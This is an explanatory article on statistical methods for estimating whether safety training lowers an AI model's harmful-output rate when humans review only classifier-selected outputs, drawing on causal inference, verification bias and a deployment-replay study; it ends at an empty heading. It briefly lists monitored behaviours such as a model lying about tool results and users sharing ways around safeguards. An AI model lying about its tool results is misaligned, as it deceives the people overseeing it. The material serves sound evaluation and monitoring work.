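Zivich and Lu write the procedure as a stack of equations that the computer solves together. Let m(A, X; β) be the model's predicted risk, with coefficients β, and let Ŷ¹ and Ŷ⁰ be a person's predictions under vaccine and placebo. For a logistic regression with terms for treatment and pain, the equations are:

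Σ Sᵢ [Yᵢ − m(Aᵢ, Xᵢ; β)] (1, Aᵢ, Xᵢ) = 0

Σ Aᵢ (Ŷᵢ¹ − μ¹) = 0

Σ (1 − Aᵢ) (Ŷᵢ⁰ − μ⁰) = 0

(μ¹ − μ⁰) − ψ = 0

The first line contains three equations, one for each coefficient, and software usually fits a logistic regression by solving them. The factor Sᵢ removes people who dropped out. In the second line, Aᵢ removes the placebo group, so μ¹ is the average prediction among people who got the vaccine. The third line gives the average prediction among people who got the placebo, and the last line defines the effect. Deleting Aᵢ and (1 − Aᵢ) from the two middle lines turns the stack into standard g-computation.

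Solving the equations together gives a standard error that accounts for two sources of uncertainty: the people in the trial are a sample, and the coefficients β are estimates. An analyst who treated the predictions as real data would miss most of this uncertainty. Suppose Breskin and colleagues' trial had 1,000 people in each group and the analyst estimated a separate risk for each combination of treatment and pain. The spread of the predictions alone would imply a standard error of about 0.003 for the effect. The correct figure is about 0.049, 16 times as large, partly because the predicted risk for all 690 people who had pain after the vaccine comes from the data of only 69 people.

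The empirical sandwich variance estimator accounts for both sources of uncertainty. If g is a person's contribution to the stack and θ is the full list of unknowns, the estimated variance of θ is B⁻¹M(B⁻¹)ᵀ divided by the number of people. M is the average of ggᵀ and measures how much the contributions vary between people. B is the average of −∂g/∂θ and measures how the equations respond when the unknowns change. Because changing β changes the predictions, B brings the uncertainty about β into the estimated variance of ψ. Bootstrapping, which means refitting everything on many resampled copies of the data, could give a similar result but takes more computing.

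Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. In the trial with 1,000 people per group, the standard error from comparing only the people who finished would be about 0.028, while the adapted method's would be about 0.049.

The sandwich estimator also restricts the choice of model. Zivich and Lu warn that the standard version does not work with the lasso, which drops weak predictors automatically, and that the underlying theory excludes models whose fitting problem can have several solutions, such as neural networks. If the analyst uses the data to choose the model's variables, the stack has to include that choice too. A developer who predicts harm with a large neural network would need a different way to calculate the uncertainty.

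### How well it worked in simulation

Zivich and Lu tested the method on a modified version of the vaccine example, in which health and pain are continuous scores and the vaccine raises the average pain score by 2. The true effect is −0.219. About 20% of participants have missing outcomes. They generated 5,000 datasets of 1,000 people each and ran four methods on every dataset. Bias is the average estimate minus the true effect, and coverage is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

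| Method | Bias | Standard deviation of estimates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people who finished | −0.028 | 0.035 | 87% |
| Standard g-computation | −0.144 | 0.035 | 2% |
| Adapted g-computation | −0.001 | 0.036 | 95% |
| Inverse probability weighting | −0.001 | 0.039 | 95% |

Standard g-computation estimated an average effect of −0.363, well over 1.5 times the true effect and worse than the estimate with no correction. Among people with the same pain score in this simulation, those who received the placebo were on average one standard deviation less healthy than those who received the treatment. A developer who adjusts for the signal in the usual way could therefore make the estimate worse, as Breskin and colleagues' example had already shown on a smaller scale.

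The uncorrected comparison's 87% coverage depends on the small sample. The comparison's bias is slightly smaller than its standard error when the trial has 1,000 people. With 100,000 people, a more realistic number for a developer's outputs, the interval would almost never contain the true value.

Zivich and Lu designed the simulation to check their algebra and deliberately made the selection bias strong. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. They suggest that other researchers compare the estimators under different selection mechanisms and sample sizes.

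### Weighting instead of predicting

The fourth method in the table, inverse probability weighting, weights each observed outcome by one divided by its chance of being observed, instead of modeling the outcome. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain this in *Causal Inference* with an imaginary trial of wasabi. Of 20 people with heart disease who ate wasabi, only 4 stayed in the trial, so each of the 4 counts five times to represent all 20. They also include a diagram with the same structure as the vaccine example, and conclude that weighting removes the bias there but comparing people with the same symptoms does not.

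In Breskin and colleagues' trial, people with pain had a 10% chance of finishing, so those who finished get a weight of 10. People without pain had a 90% chance, so those who finished get a weight of 1.11. In the placebo group, the 29 finishers with pain count as 290 people, and the 639 without pain count as 710. This restores the group's original mix of people with and without pain and gives the correct risk of 45%.

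The population formula that Zivich and Lu print for this method needs a small correction. It reads:

μᵃ = E[ Y × I(A = a) × S / Pr(S = 1 | X) ]

The indicator I(A = a) is 1 for people in group a and 0 for everyone else, so the other group adds only zeros to the average. The formula therefore gives the risk multiplied by the share of people in group a. With two equal groups, it would halve both risks and the effect. Dividing by Pr(A = a) corrects this. The omission doesn't affect the simulation results, because the estimating equations that Zivich and Lu give for the method divide by the total weight in each group.

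The formula also assumes that the chance of finishing depends on pain and not directly on the treatment. The equivalent assumption can easily fail in a review queue. A developer might, for example, read a larger share of the new version's flagged outputs in the weeks after a release. The weights then have to use a separate chance of review for each version. With both changes, the formula becomes:

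μᵃ = E[ Y × I(A = a) × S / Pr(S = 1 | A = a, X) ] / Pr(A = a)

Adapted g-computation needs no such change, because it already computes the inner average separately for each version. Breskin and colleagues note that their derivation still holds if the treatment directly affects who drops out, and Cinelli and Pearl agree.

Zivich and Lu prefer g-computation partly because it tends to be more precise. In their simulation, the weighted estimates varied about 8% more. They also point out that weighting can require several models, one for each source of bias. But a developer can set and log the chance that an output is reviewed, whereas researchers running a trial have to estimate the chance that a patient drops out.

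*PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for checking content quality that passes some items automatically and has people audit a sample of them with recorded probabilities. To estimate the share of bad items that get through, the operators weight each audited item by one divided by its audit probability. They also cap extreme weights, which stops a few items from dominating the estimate but can reintroduce some bias.

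### From patients to outputs

For model outputs, the first step of the derivation requires the developer to assign prompts to versions at random. The third requires reviewed outputs to be as likely to be harmful as unreviewed outputs from the same version with the same signal. Reviewers must also read some outputs at every signal value. If they read only flagged outputs, as in the earlier example of the blunt and gentle versions, the inner average is undefined for unflagged outputs, and the method can't estimate the effect without further assumptions.

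Model outputs also differ from the vaccine trial because the outcome comes before the signal. A harmful answer can directly raise a classifier's score, whereas catching a disease months later cannot cause pain on the day of the injection. The causal diagram therefore needs an arrow from harm to the signal, in addition to the arrows from the user's intent. Zivich and Lu note that their examples leave out settings where outcomes influence selection, and that estimating an effect for the whole sample could be difficult there.

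The derivation still holds after this change if harm affects review only through the recorded signal. Suppose reviewers read a random half of the outputs that score 0.8. A harmful output is more likely to get that score, but once it does, it is no more likely to be read than a harmless output with the same score. The third step requires only this. It would fail if harm affected review in some other way, for example if user complaints about harmful answers led to reviews but did not appear in the recorded signal.

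The arrow can also point the other way, when an early classifier score triggers instructions that steer the answer. Breskin and colleagues' derivation allows for the equivalent arrow from pain to disease, but the developer would still have to record the early score.

If the signal has only a few categories, such as "unflagged", "flagged" and "reported by a user", the developer can do the whole calculation with counts. Let nₐ be the number of outputs from version a and nₐₓ the number of those with signal x. If reviewers labelled rₐₓ of them and found hₐₓ harmful, the estimated harmful-output rate is:

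Σₓ (nₐₓ / nₐ) × (hₐₓ / rₐₓ)

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. They divide a population into groups, estimate an average within each group, and combine the averages according to the groups' true sizes. The developer does this separately for each version and subtracts one result from the other. In this simple case, weighting gives exactly the same answer as g-computation if the analyst estimates the chance of review separately for every combination of version and signal.

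### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have used nearly the same arithmetic since 1983, when Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias. This bias arises when doctors evaluate a cheap test against an expensive or invasive one, but give the second test mainly to patients who tested positive on the first. The first test corresponds to the signal and the second to the review.

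*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A cheap test is positive for 170 people, and doctors verify all of them and find 80 with the disease. Of the 830 people who test negative, doctors verify 83 and find 2 with the disease. Of the 253 people verified, 82 (32%) have the disease. Weighting the disease rate among verified people in each group by that group's share of the 1,000 people gives 0.17 × 80/170 + 0.83 × 2/83 = 10%, which matches the true rate.

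Begg and Greenes wanted to know the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects. The denominator of their formula is this weighted average. The corrected sensitivity is 0.08/0.10, or 80%, whereas an estimate from the verified patients alone would be 98%. A developer needs only the denominator, calculated once for each version.

The correction can change a result drastically based on very few cases. Alonzo describes a study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain, in which doctors used a heart scan to look for coronary artery disease. Only 78 patients had the more invasive test that could confirm it. The correction cut the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. Most of that change came from the 28 verified patients with negative scans, who represented all 407 patients with negative scans. Of those 28, 15 had the disease.

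As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, the method assumes that doctors choose whom to verify based only on the test result. If they had sent patients with negative scans for further tests because those patients looked ill in other ways, disease would be less common among the other 379, and the true sensitivity would be higher than 24%. A developer would make a similar mistake by using a few unflagged outputs that staff had read because they seemed suspicious for other reasons.

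Researchers on verification bias have also combined prediction with weighting. If ρ is an output's predicted chance of harm and π is its chance of review, the developer can average this quantity over each version's outputs:

S × Y/π − (S − π) × ρ/π

For an output nobody reviewed, this is just the prediction ρ. For a reviewed output, it is the prediction plus the prediction error, Y − ρ, divided by the chance of review. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the review chances are correct. Alonzo reports that he and Pepe recommended this approach for evaluating medical tests with continuous results. Zivich and Lu suggest developing a similar estimator for their own problem. It would suit a developer who logs the true chances of review, because errors in the harm model would then reduce precision without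 causing bias in large samples.

### Related work on AI systems

No published study appears to use the adapted estimator on an AI system. The closest work deals with selection in other kinds of AI evaluation.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use post-stratification to estimate how satisfied users are with a language model when only a few leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations. In their simulations, unhappy users were more likely to leave feedback than happy users, even on the same topic, so grouping by topic could not remove the bias. Every variant without good prior information about users' feedback habits missed the true satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding rough information about how often users leave a thumbs-up, and how much more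 often they leave a thumbs-down, reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula that shows how much bias an adjustment can remove. For the outputs of one version, it becomes:

Harm rate among reviewed outputs − harm rate among all outputs = Cov(Y, S) / Pr(S = 1)

The covariance measures how strongly harm and review are associated. It has two parts, one from differences between signal values and one from the association that remains among outputs with the same signal value. Selection exchangeability means that the remaining association is zero at every signal value. A developer usually can't check this, because the unreviewed outputs have no labels.

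Pan and Pan could check the equivalent condition because they had outcomes for every case. They studied tests in which researchers edit a step in a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes as it should. Some researchers run these tests only on questions the model originally answered correctly. For GLM-5.3, this restriction raised the measured success rate by 7.4 percentage points on 1,000 arithmetic tasks. Pan and Pan then grouped the tasks by the number of operations that could be edited, as a rough measure of difficulty. Differences between these groups accounted for only 42.8% of that increase, and for no larger a share in any of the four models they tested.

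The number of operations was only a stand-in for whatever made the models answer correctly. A review signal should work better because the developer's system uses it to decide which outputs people read, but this advantage depends on recording everything that influences the decision.

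## A worked example with two versions of a model

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer randomly assigns two million prompts to two versions of a model, one million to each. A classifier flags some of the outputs. Reviewers then label half of the flagged outputs and 5% of the unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the reviewed outputs in each group have exactly the same harm rate as the whole group.

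| | Old, flagged | Old, unflagged | New, flagged | New, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| True harm rate | 30% | 0.2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Harmful outputs | 6,000 | 1,960 | 4,000 | 1,980 |
| Reviewed | 10,000 | 49,000 | 5,000 | 49,500 |
| Harmful among reviewed | 3,000 | 98 | 2,000 | 99 |

The developer sees only the first row and the last two. The true rate of harmful outputs fell from 7,960 to 5,980 per million, a drop of 0.198 percentage points.

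### What each method reports

| Method | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviews alone | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All reviews pooled | 5.25% | 3.85% | −1.40 |
| Standard g-computation | 0.647% | 0.797% | +0.150 |
| Adapted g-computation | 0.796% | 0.598% | −0.198 |

In the flagged reviews alone, the share of outputs that are harmful rises by ten points after the training, even though the number of harmful ones falls by 2,000. The share rises because the training halved the number of flags, and 8,000 of the 10,000 flags it removed were on harmless outputs. The margin of error is less than two points, so the rise would look like a solid finding.

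**Pooling all reviews** overrepresents flagged outputs, because reviewers read them at ten times the rate of unflagged ones. They make up 17% of the old version's reviews but only 2% of its traffic. The pooled estimate gets the direction of the change right here, but it makes the fall seven times too large. The direction depends on how many outputs the reviewers read. If they had read all 10,000 of the new version's flagged outputs as a precaution after the release, the pooled rate would have risen from 5.25% to 6.89%, with no change in either model.

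**Standard g-computation.** As in the vaccine example, this method applies the pooled share of flagged outputs, here 1.5%, to both versions. In effect, it removes 5,000 flagged outputs per million from the old version and adds 5,000 per million to the new one. But the new version became safer by producing fewer flagged outputs. The method cancels that improvement and leaves only the higher harm rate among flagged outputs, so the training appears to have increased harm.

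**Adapted g-computation.** Each version keeps its own share of flagged outputs:

- Old: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.796%
- New: 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.598%

The same counts show how well the classifier works. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report both precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. In the example, precision rises from 30% to 40%, while recall falls from 75% to 67%. A developer who reads only flagged outputs can calculate precision but not recall, and so would not see that the classifier now misses a larger share of harmful outputs.

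### How precise the estimate is

Reviewers rarely find exactly the expected number of harmful outputs. For one version, let Wₓ be the share of outputs with signal x, pₓ their harm rate, rₓ the number reviewed, n the number of outputs and μ the overall harm rate. The variance of the estimated rate is approximately:

Σₓ Wₓ² pₓ(1 − pₓ)/rₓ + Σₓ Wₓ(pₓ − μ)²/n

The first sum covers the uncertainty from reading only some of the outputs. It weights each group's variance by the square of the group's share, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) describes. The second sum accounts for the slightly different number of flags that another million prompts would produce.

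Adding the two versions' variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.031 points for the difference. The 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to −0.14, so the developer can be confident that harm fell. If the same number of reviews were spread at random over all traffic, the standard error would be 0.049.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for a fixed set of outputs, so the uncertainty falls to zero once people have read them all. Here the formula gives 0.029. The larger figure is the right one for the effect of training, because the two versions answered different prompts and chance differences between those prompts add to the uncertainty.

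About 83% of the variance comes from the unflagged reviews, although there are 98,500 of them and only 15,000 flagged reviews. Each harmful output that reviewers find in the unflagged group stands for 20 in the traffic, compared with two for each one in the flagged group. Reading every flagged output would lower the standard error only from 0.031 to 0.030.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many harmful outputs the reviewers find in the unflagged group. If they find k, the estimated harm rate for that group has a relative error of roughly 1/√k, so 98 cases give an error of about 10%. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a similar result for regression models, showing that the information in the data grows with the number of rare events rather than the size of the dataset.

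The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. Suppose instead that the harmful unflagged outputs came from a few persistent users, each of whom received 100 of them. A 5% sample would catch about five per user, and the variance from the unflagged group would be nearly six times as large.

### When reviewers read few unflagged outputs

Suppose the reviewers read only 490 unflagged outputs from the old version and 495 from the new one, and as many flagged outputs as before. They would expect to find about one harmful output in each unflagged sample. The standard error rises to about 0.28 points, and the 95% interval around the true effect runs from −0.75 to +0.35. The true effect hasn't changed, but the interval now includes zero, so the reviewers can no longer reliably distinguish the effect from no effect.

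Each harmful output in these small samples adds 0.2 points to its version's estimated rate, as much as the whole effect of the training. About a third of the time, the new version's sample would contain more harmful outputs than the old version's, and the estimated effect would be zero or an increase in the rate of harmful outputs.

The usual formula can also understate this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard interval shrinks to zero width when a sample contains no failures. With 490 reviews and a true harm rate of 0.2%, that would happen 37% of the time, and the 95% interval for the unflagged rate would contain the true rate only about 62% of the time. If neither sample contained a harmful output, the developer would calculate a fall of 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.013, which would look more precise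 than the result based on 98,500 unflagged reviews.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, or a Bayesian one. For zero harmful outputs in 490 reviews, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 0.78%, which fairly reflects the developer's uncertainty. Their simple Bayesian method needs more care when harms are rare. It initially treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless output to the data. A single harmful output in 490 reviews would then give an average estimate of 0.41%, about twice the observed rate. Their main simulations drew the true rates evenly from that range, so they are a weak test for harms this rare.

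Medical researchers have run into the same problem when correcting for verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an imaginary cancer screening study of 500 people. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those biopsies find cancer and 87% if only one does. They also recalculated a real study of a self-collected test for human papillomavirus, with 435 participants, and found that a single missed case would have lowered the reported corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%.

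Their simulations suggest that doing many reviews overall does not solve this. In one, 60% of 5,000 patients had the definitive test, but almost none of those patients had scored low on the first test. The 95% intervals for the first test's accuracy contained the true value only 67% of the time.

Many real harms are rarer than the one in this example. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and harmful replies to those messages must be rarer. If 0.01% of unflagged outputs were harmful, reviewers who checked 49,000 of them would find only about five harmful ones.

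*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests with a budget of 1,024 labelled outputs. When these outputs were sampled directly, no failures turned up for most of the targets. The paper's method samples in a way that makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. It tracked failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. On more realistic coding tasks, its estimates could be far too low when the amplified sample missed many of the ways the model fails, or far too high when the sample happened to include one rare failure.

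### When the signal is a continuous score

Many classifiers produce a score as well as a flag. The developer can divide the scores into bins and use the same arithmetic as before. Liu and colleagues tested how much a further statistical correction helps, using human preferences between answers and judgments of whether sources supported an answer. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Without bins, corrections on the preference data reduced it by 4% to 38%. The outcomes in these tests were much more common than most harms, so the figures may not apply to a safety review.

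Bins work less well when there are few reviews. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 labels, using ten bins for each type of task created 40 groups, 30 of which had only two labels. Five bins gave better estimates. Bins can also leave some bias if reviewers favour the highest-scoring outputs within each bin. A regression model can help with both problems by treating harm as a smooth function of the score, so that each prediction also uses reviews of outputs with similar scores.

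In return, the developer has to assume that the model has the right shape. Zivich and Lu make this assumption explicitly for continuous signals. It was easy to satisfy in their simulated data, because a logistic regression with separate terms for treatment and pain fits those data almost perfectly.

The same kind of regression fails in the worked example, even though the signal there is just a flag. With one term for the version and one for the flag, it assumes that the training multiplied the odds of harm by the same factor in flagged and unflagged outputs. In fact, the odds rose by 56% among flagged outputs and did not change among unflagged ones. Fitted to the full set of reviews, the model gives these results:

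| | Observed | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, flagged | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| New version, flagged | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| Old version, unflagged | 0.200% | 0.159% |
| New version, unflagged | 0.200% | 0.241% |
| Estimated effect, in points | −0.198 | −0.126 |

The 5,000 harmful outputs in the flagged reviews dominate the fit, so the statistical model applies their pattern to the unflagged outputs, which make up at least 98% of traffic. The resulting errors look tiny, but they cause the estimate to miss more than a third of the improvement. Adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of training differ between flagged and unflagged outputs, removes these errors.

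With only 490 and 495 unflagged reviews, the model without the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.06 points instead of 0.28. Its estimate would be a fall of 0.11 points on average, and would usually be closer to the truth than the correct model's. But this holds only if the assumption of no interaction is just mildly wrong. Training might also have taught the new version to phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier misses. If 0.5% of its unflagged outputs were harmful as a result, total harm would have risen by 0.10 points, but the estimate from the model without the interaction would be a fall of 0.05 points on average.

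Statisticians have argued over a similar case. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) simulated a survey in which half the answers were missing. Their regression model was wrong, but in one sample it explained 81% of the variation and the usual checks found no obvious problem. The bias in its estimate was small, though with 1,000 people it exceeded half a standard error, enough to start distorting tests and confidence intervals. They warn that a wrong model can seriously distort the estimate when the people who answer are very different from those who don't, because the model then has to extrapolate. Even so, this simple regression beat every doubly robust method they tried when the model for the chance of answering was also wrong.

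In *Performance of Double-Robust Estimators When "Inverse Probability" Weights Are Highly Variable*, a comment published with the paper, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) attribute the regression's success to lucky extrapolation. When they swapped the observed and missing halves of the data, all the doubly robust methods beat the regression. Since an analyst with real data can't tell which situation applies, they advise trying several models and reporting how much the answer changes, or not estimating the average at all.

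A developer who sets the chances of review can instead use the doubly robust correction to fix the harm model's errors. In the worked example, the model without the interaction predicts 119 harmful outputs among the new version's unflagged reviews, but reviewers find 99. Each of those reviews stands for 20 outputs, so the correction subtracts about 400 harmful outputs per million. It also adds about 40 for the opposite error among flagged outputs. Together, these changes bring the new version's rate from 0.634% to the true 0.598%. The same correction raises the old version's rate from 0.760% to 0.796%. But it can't make up for a lack of reviews. When only 490 and 495 unflagged outputs are reviewed for the two versions, each review stands for 2,000 outputs, and the standard error is back to about 0.28 percentage points.

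## Comparisons over time, when users and prompts also change

Many comparisons between versions lack random assignment. The developer switches everyone to the new version on a release date, then compares outputs from before and after. The prompts may have changed between the two periods, which can hide an effect of the training or create a false one.

Suppose 1% of prompts are risky before the release and 2% after it. The old version answers 40% of risky prompts harmfully and the new version 20%. Both answer 0.1% of other prompts harmfully.

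- Before: 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.499%
- After: 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.498%

The training halved the rate of harmful outputs on risky prompts, but the overall rate barely moved because users sent twice as many risky prompts. Labelling every output would not change this, since these are already the true rates. With the old mix of prompts, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.299%.

The size of the effect depends on which prompts the developer averages over. With the old mix of prompts, the training lowers the harmful-output rate by 0.20 percentage points. With the new mix, the old version's rate would have been 0.898%, so the training lowers the rate by 0.40 points. Averaged over both periods, with equal traffic in each, the reduction is 0.30 points. A developer who reports a whole-traffic effect therefore has to say which traffic it covers.

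### Adjusting for prompts and review in turn

Zivich and Lu work through a second medical example, about whether a common type of antidepressant affects the risk of lung cancer over ten years. The groups differ from the start, and some outcomes are missing. Smoking (Z) is related to both taking the drug and getting cancer. A cardiovascular risk score (X) affects who stays in the study. Depression influences both the score and who takes the drug, and hazards at work influence both the score and cancer, but neither depression nor the hazards are measured.

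Adjusting for smoking alone leaves the bias from dropout. Adding the score to the same adjustment creates a new bias, because the score is a collider. Among people with the same score, those who take the drug and those who don't will tend to differ in their exposure to hazards at work. Zivich and Lu deal with this by averaging over the score first and over smoking afterwards:

E[Yᵃ] = E{ E[ E(Y | A = a, Z, X, S = 1) | A = a, Z ] }

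For model outputs, the innermost average is the harm rate among version a's reviewed outputs with given prompt features and a given signal. The middle average is over the signals of all of version a's outputs, reviewed or not, for prompts with those features. The outer average is over the features of all prompts from both periods.

The derivation has five steps:

1. E[Yᵃ] = E[ E(Yᵃ | Z) ]. This splits the prompts by their features, using the law of iterated expectations.
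2. E[ E(Yᵃ | Z) ] = E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Z) ]. Among prompts with the same features, those that version a answered must be no more or less prone to harm than the others. Prompts with each set of features must also have some chance of reaching each version.
3. E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Z) ] = E{ E[ E(Yᵃ | A = a, Z, X) | A = a, Z ] }. This splits version a's outputs by signal, within each set of features.
4. The innermost average can be restricted to S = 1 if selection exchangeability and positivity hold among outputs with the same version, features and signal.
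5. Causal consistency allows the recorded harm Y to replace Yᵃ.

The paper's appendix misprints the condition for step 4 by leaving out S. The proof needs Yᵃ ⫫ S, given A, Z and X.

Safety training changes the signal, unlike the drug in the antidepressant example, which does not affect the risk score. The derivation still works for model outputs because it averages version a's signals only over version a's outputs. If every prompt had the same features, the formula would reduce to the single-step formula for the vaccine trial.

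We can apply it to the risky prompts by adding a classifier that flags some of the answers:

| Answers to risky prompts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Harm rate among flagged answers | 70% | 60% |
| Harm rate among unflagged answers | 10% | 10% |

Averaging over each version's own flags gives harm rates of 40% and 20% for risky prompts. Risky prompts make up 1.5% of all prompts over both periods, and the outer average uses this share for both versions. The overall rates are then 0.699% and 0.399%, which gives the correct fall of 0.30 percentage points.

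The single-step method would correctly estimate 0.499% before the release and 0.498% after it, but comparing these figures would not reveal the training's effect. Adjusting for features and flags together, as in standard g-computation, would understate it. Over both periods combined, 30% of answers to risky prompts were flagged. Applying that share to both versions would give harm rates of 28% and 25% for risky prompts, a fall of 3 points when the true fall was 20.

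### The two regressions

When the features or signals take many values, the analyst replaces the inner averages with regressions:

1. Fit a model of harm given version, features and signal, using only reviewed outputs.
2. Use it to predict the chance of harm for every output, with the version set to a.
3. Fit a second model to those predictions, using version and features but not the signal.
4. Use the second model to predict harm for every prompt with the version set to a, and average the results.
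5. Repeat for the other version and subtract.

The second regression averages out the signal separately for each version. Zivich and Lu expect analysts will usually fit it separately for each treatment group, or with equivalent interaction terms, because this requires weaker assumptions than a model with shared coefficients.

A simulation tested the method on 5,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with about half the outcomes missing and a true effect of −0.205. Comparing only people with known outcomes gave a bias of 0.037, so the average estimate was about −0.168. Adjusting for smoking and the risk score together left a bias of 0.029, slightly more than the 0.025 left by adjusting for smoking alone. The iterated method reduced the bias to 0.004, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

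Inverse probability weighting had almost no bias in the same simulation. It divides each known outcome by the probability that a person with those features received the treatment and by the probability that the outcome was observed. For these probabilities, a developer would use the share of prompts with given features that reached each version and the logged chance of review.

### Why adjusting for the date fails

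If each version serves only one period, including the date in Z to stand in for everything else that changed violates step 2, because no prompt sent after the release could have reached the old version. A regression that includes time will still produce an estimate, but it depends on an assumption about how harm would have changed without the release, for example that an earlier trend would have continued in a straight line.

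The developer can adjust for recorded features such as topic and product, but these may not capture what changed. The analyst in the constructed example knows which prompts are risky, but if many malicious users began asking ordinary-looking chemistry questions, the developer's recorded features might not change.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved from week to week. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, although for the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. A typical difference between the weeks before and after a release could therefore easily have arisen without a new model. OpenAI also changed system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, during these deployments,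 so the variation within them could have come from changes in prompts as well as changes in users.

### How a version changes later prompts

The new version can itself change what users send. Suppose 1,000 malicious users each send one risky prompt a day for ten days or until the developer bans them. If each prompt to the old version has a 20% chance of leading to a ban, they send about 4,460 prompts in total. If the new version's answers trigger fewer flags and the chance falls to 10%, they send about 6,510.

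The share of risky prompts that lead to harm still falls from 40% to 20%, but the number of harmful outputs falls by only 27%, from about 1,790 to 1,300. The drop in the share is the training's effect on a fixed set of prompts. The 27% drop also reflects the extra prompts from users who escaped a ban.

A user who gets a refusal may also reword the request, give up or switch to another product. The model version then affects the features of later prompts, so adjusting for those features could remove some of the training's effect or introduce collider bias.

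### Releasing both versions at once

In a randomised rollout, the developer runs both versions during the same period and randomly assigns each user to one. News events and school holidays then affect both groups equally. Assigning whole users, rather than single prompts, also prevents one version's answers from influencing the prompts that the same person sends to the other. But outputs for the same user tend to be similar, so the standard error has to account for clustering by user.

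The split of traffic between versions can change over time. Suppose the new version serves 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in the second, while risky prompts rise from 1% to 2%. Pooling the weeks gives rates of 0.539% for the old version and 0.478% for the new one, a fall of only 0.06 points, because most of the new version's traffic came in the riskier week. Comparing the versions within each week gives falls of 0.20 and 0.40 points, which average to 0.30, and does not require the developer to know which prompts are risky. The week can now be part of Z because both versions were in use throughout.

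In a randomised rollout, bans and adaptation still change later prompts, but the measured effect includes those changes. To exclude them, the developer can compare only the first prompt that each user sends after assignment, provided that users don't know which version they have. This discards most of the data. The groups can also influence each other, for example if people using the old version post a way around its safeguards and people using the new one try it.

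A rollout also exposes some users to whichever version is more harmful. Keeping a small group on the old version reduces this exposure if the training worked, but leaves fewer outputs for comparison.

### Answering the same conversation twice

Two versions of a model can answer the same conversation, whereas a patient cannot live through the same year once with a vaccine and once with a placebo. The developer takes a stored conversation up to one of the user's messages and has each version write the next answer. This replay gives both versions the same prompts, with the same intent behind them even if that intent is hidden, and the user does not see the new answers.

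Replay comes close to revealing both potential outcomes for a prompt, so a developer could use it to estimate how many prompts lead to harm under both versions and how many under only one. This would take several answers per prompt because a model's outputs are partly random, but estimating the difference in average harm rates takes only one answer per prompt from each version.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., June 2026) introduced a replay method called Deployment Simulation. The developer samples recent conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grader models label the answers for known kinds. After the release, the same graders label a sample of real traffic to check the forecasts made from the simulation.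 Whether an answer is labelled no longer depends on whether a classifier flagged it, but the labels are only as accurate as the graders.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 undesired behaviours, including hateful content, unsafe help with self-harm and lying about tool results. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, traffic from developers' own applications and conversations with attached files. If people planning harm are more likely to withhold permission, both the harm rate and the effect of training could differ in the missing traffic.

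Replay can measure a training effect correctly and still give a poor forecast of the rate after release. In the example with risky prompts, replaying the old conversations would show a fall from 0.499% to 0.299%, which is the true effect for the old prompt mix. But the rate after release would be 0.498%, about 1.7 times the forecast, because the mix changed. The developer could then replay the new conversations with the old version to find the effect for the new mix.

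Replay also leaves out what the user would have done next. Deployment Simulation regenerates only one answer, and earlier answers in the conversation come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in forecasts of misbehaviour from simulating several turns. This result does not show that bans or adaptation have little effect on total harm.

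### How accurate the forecasts were

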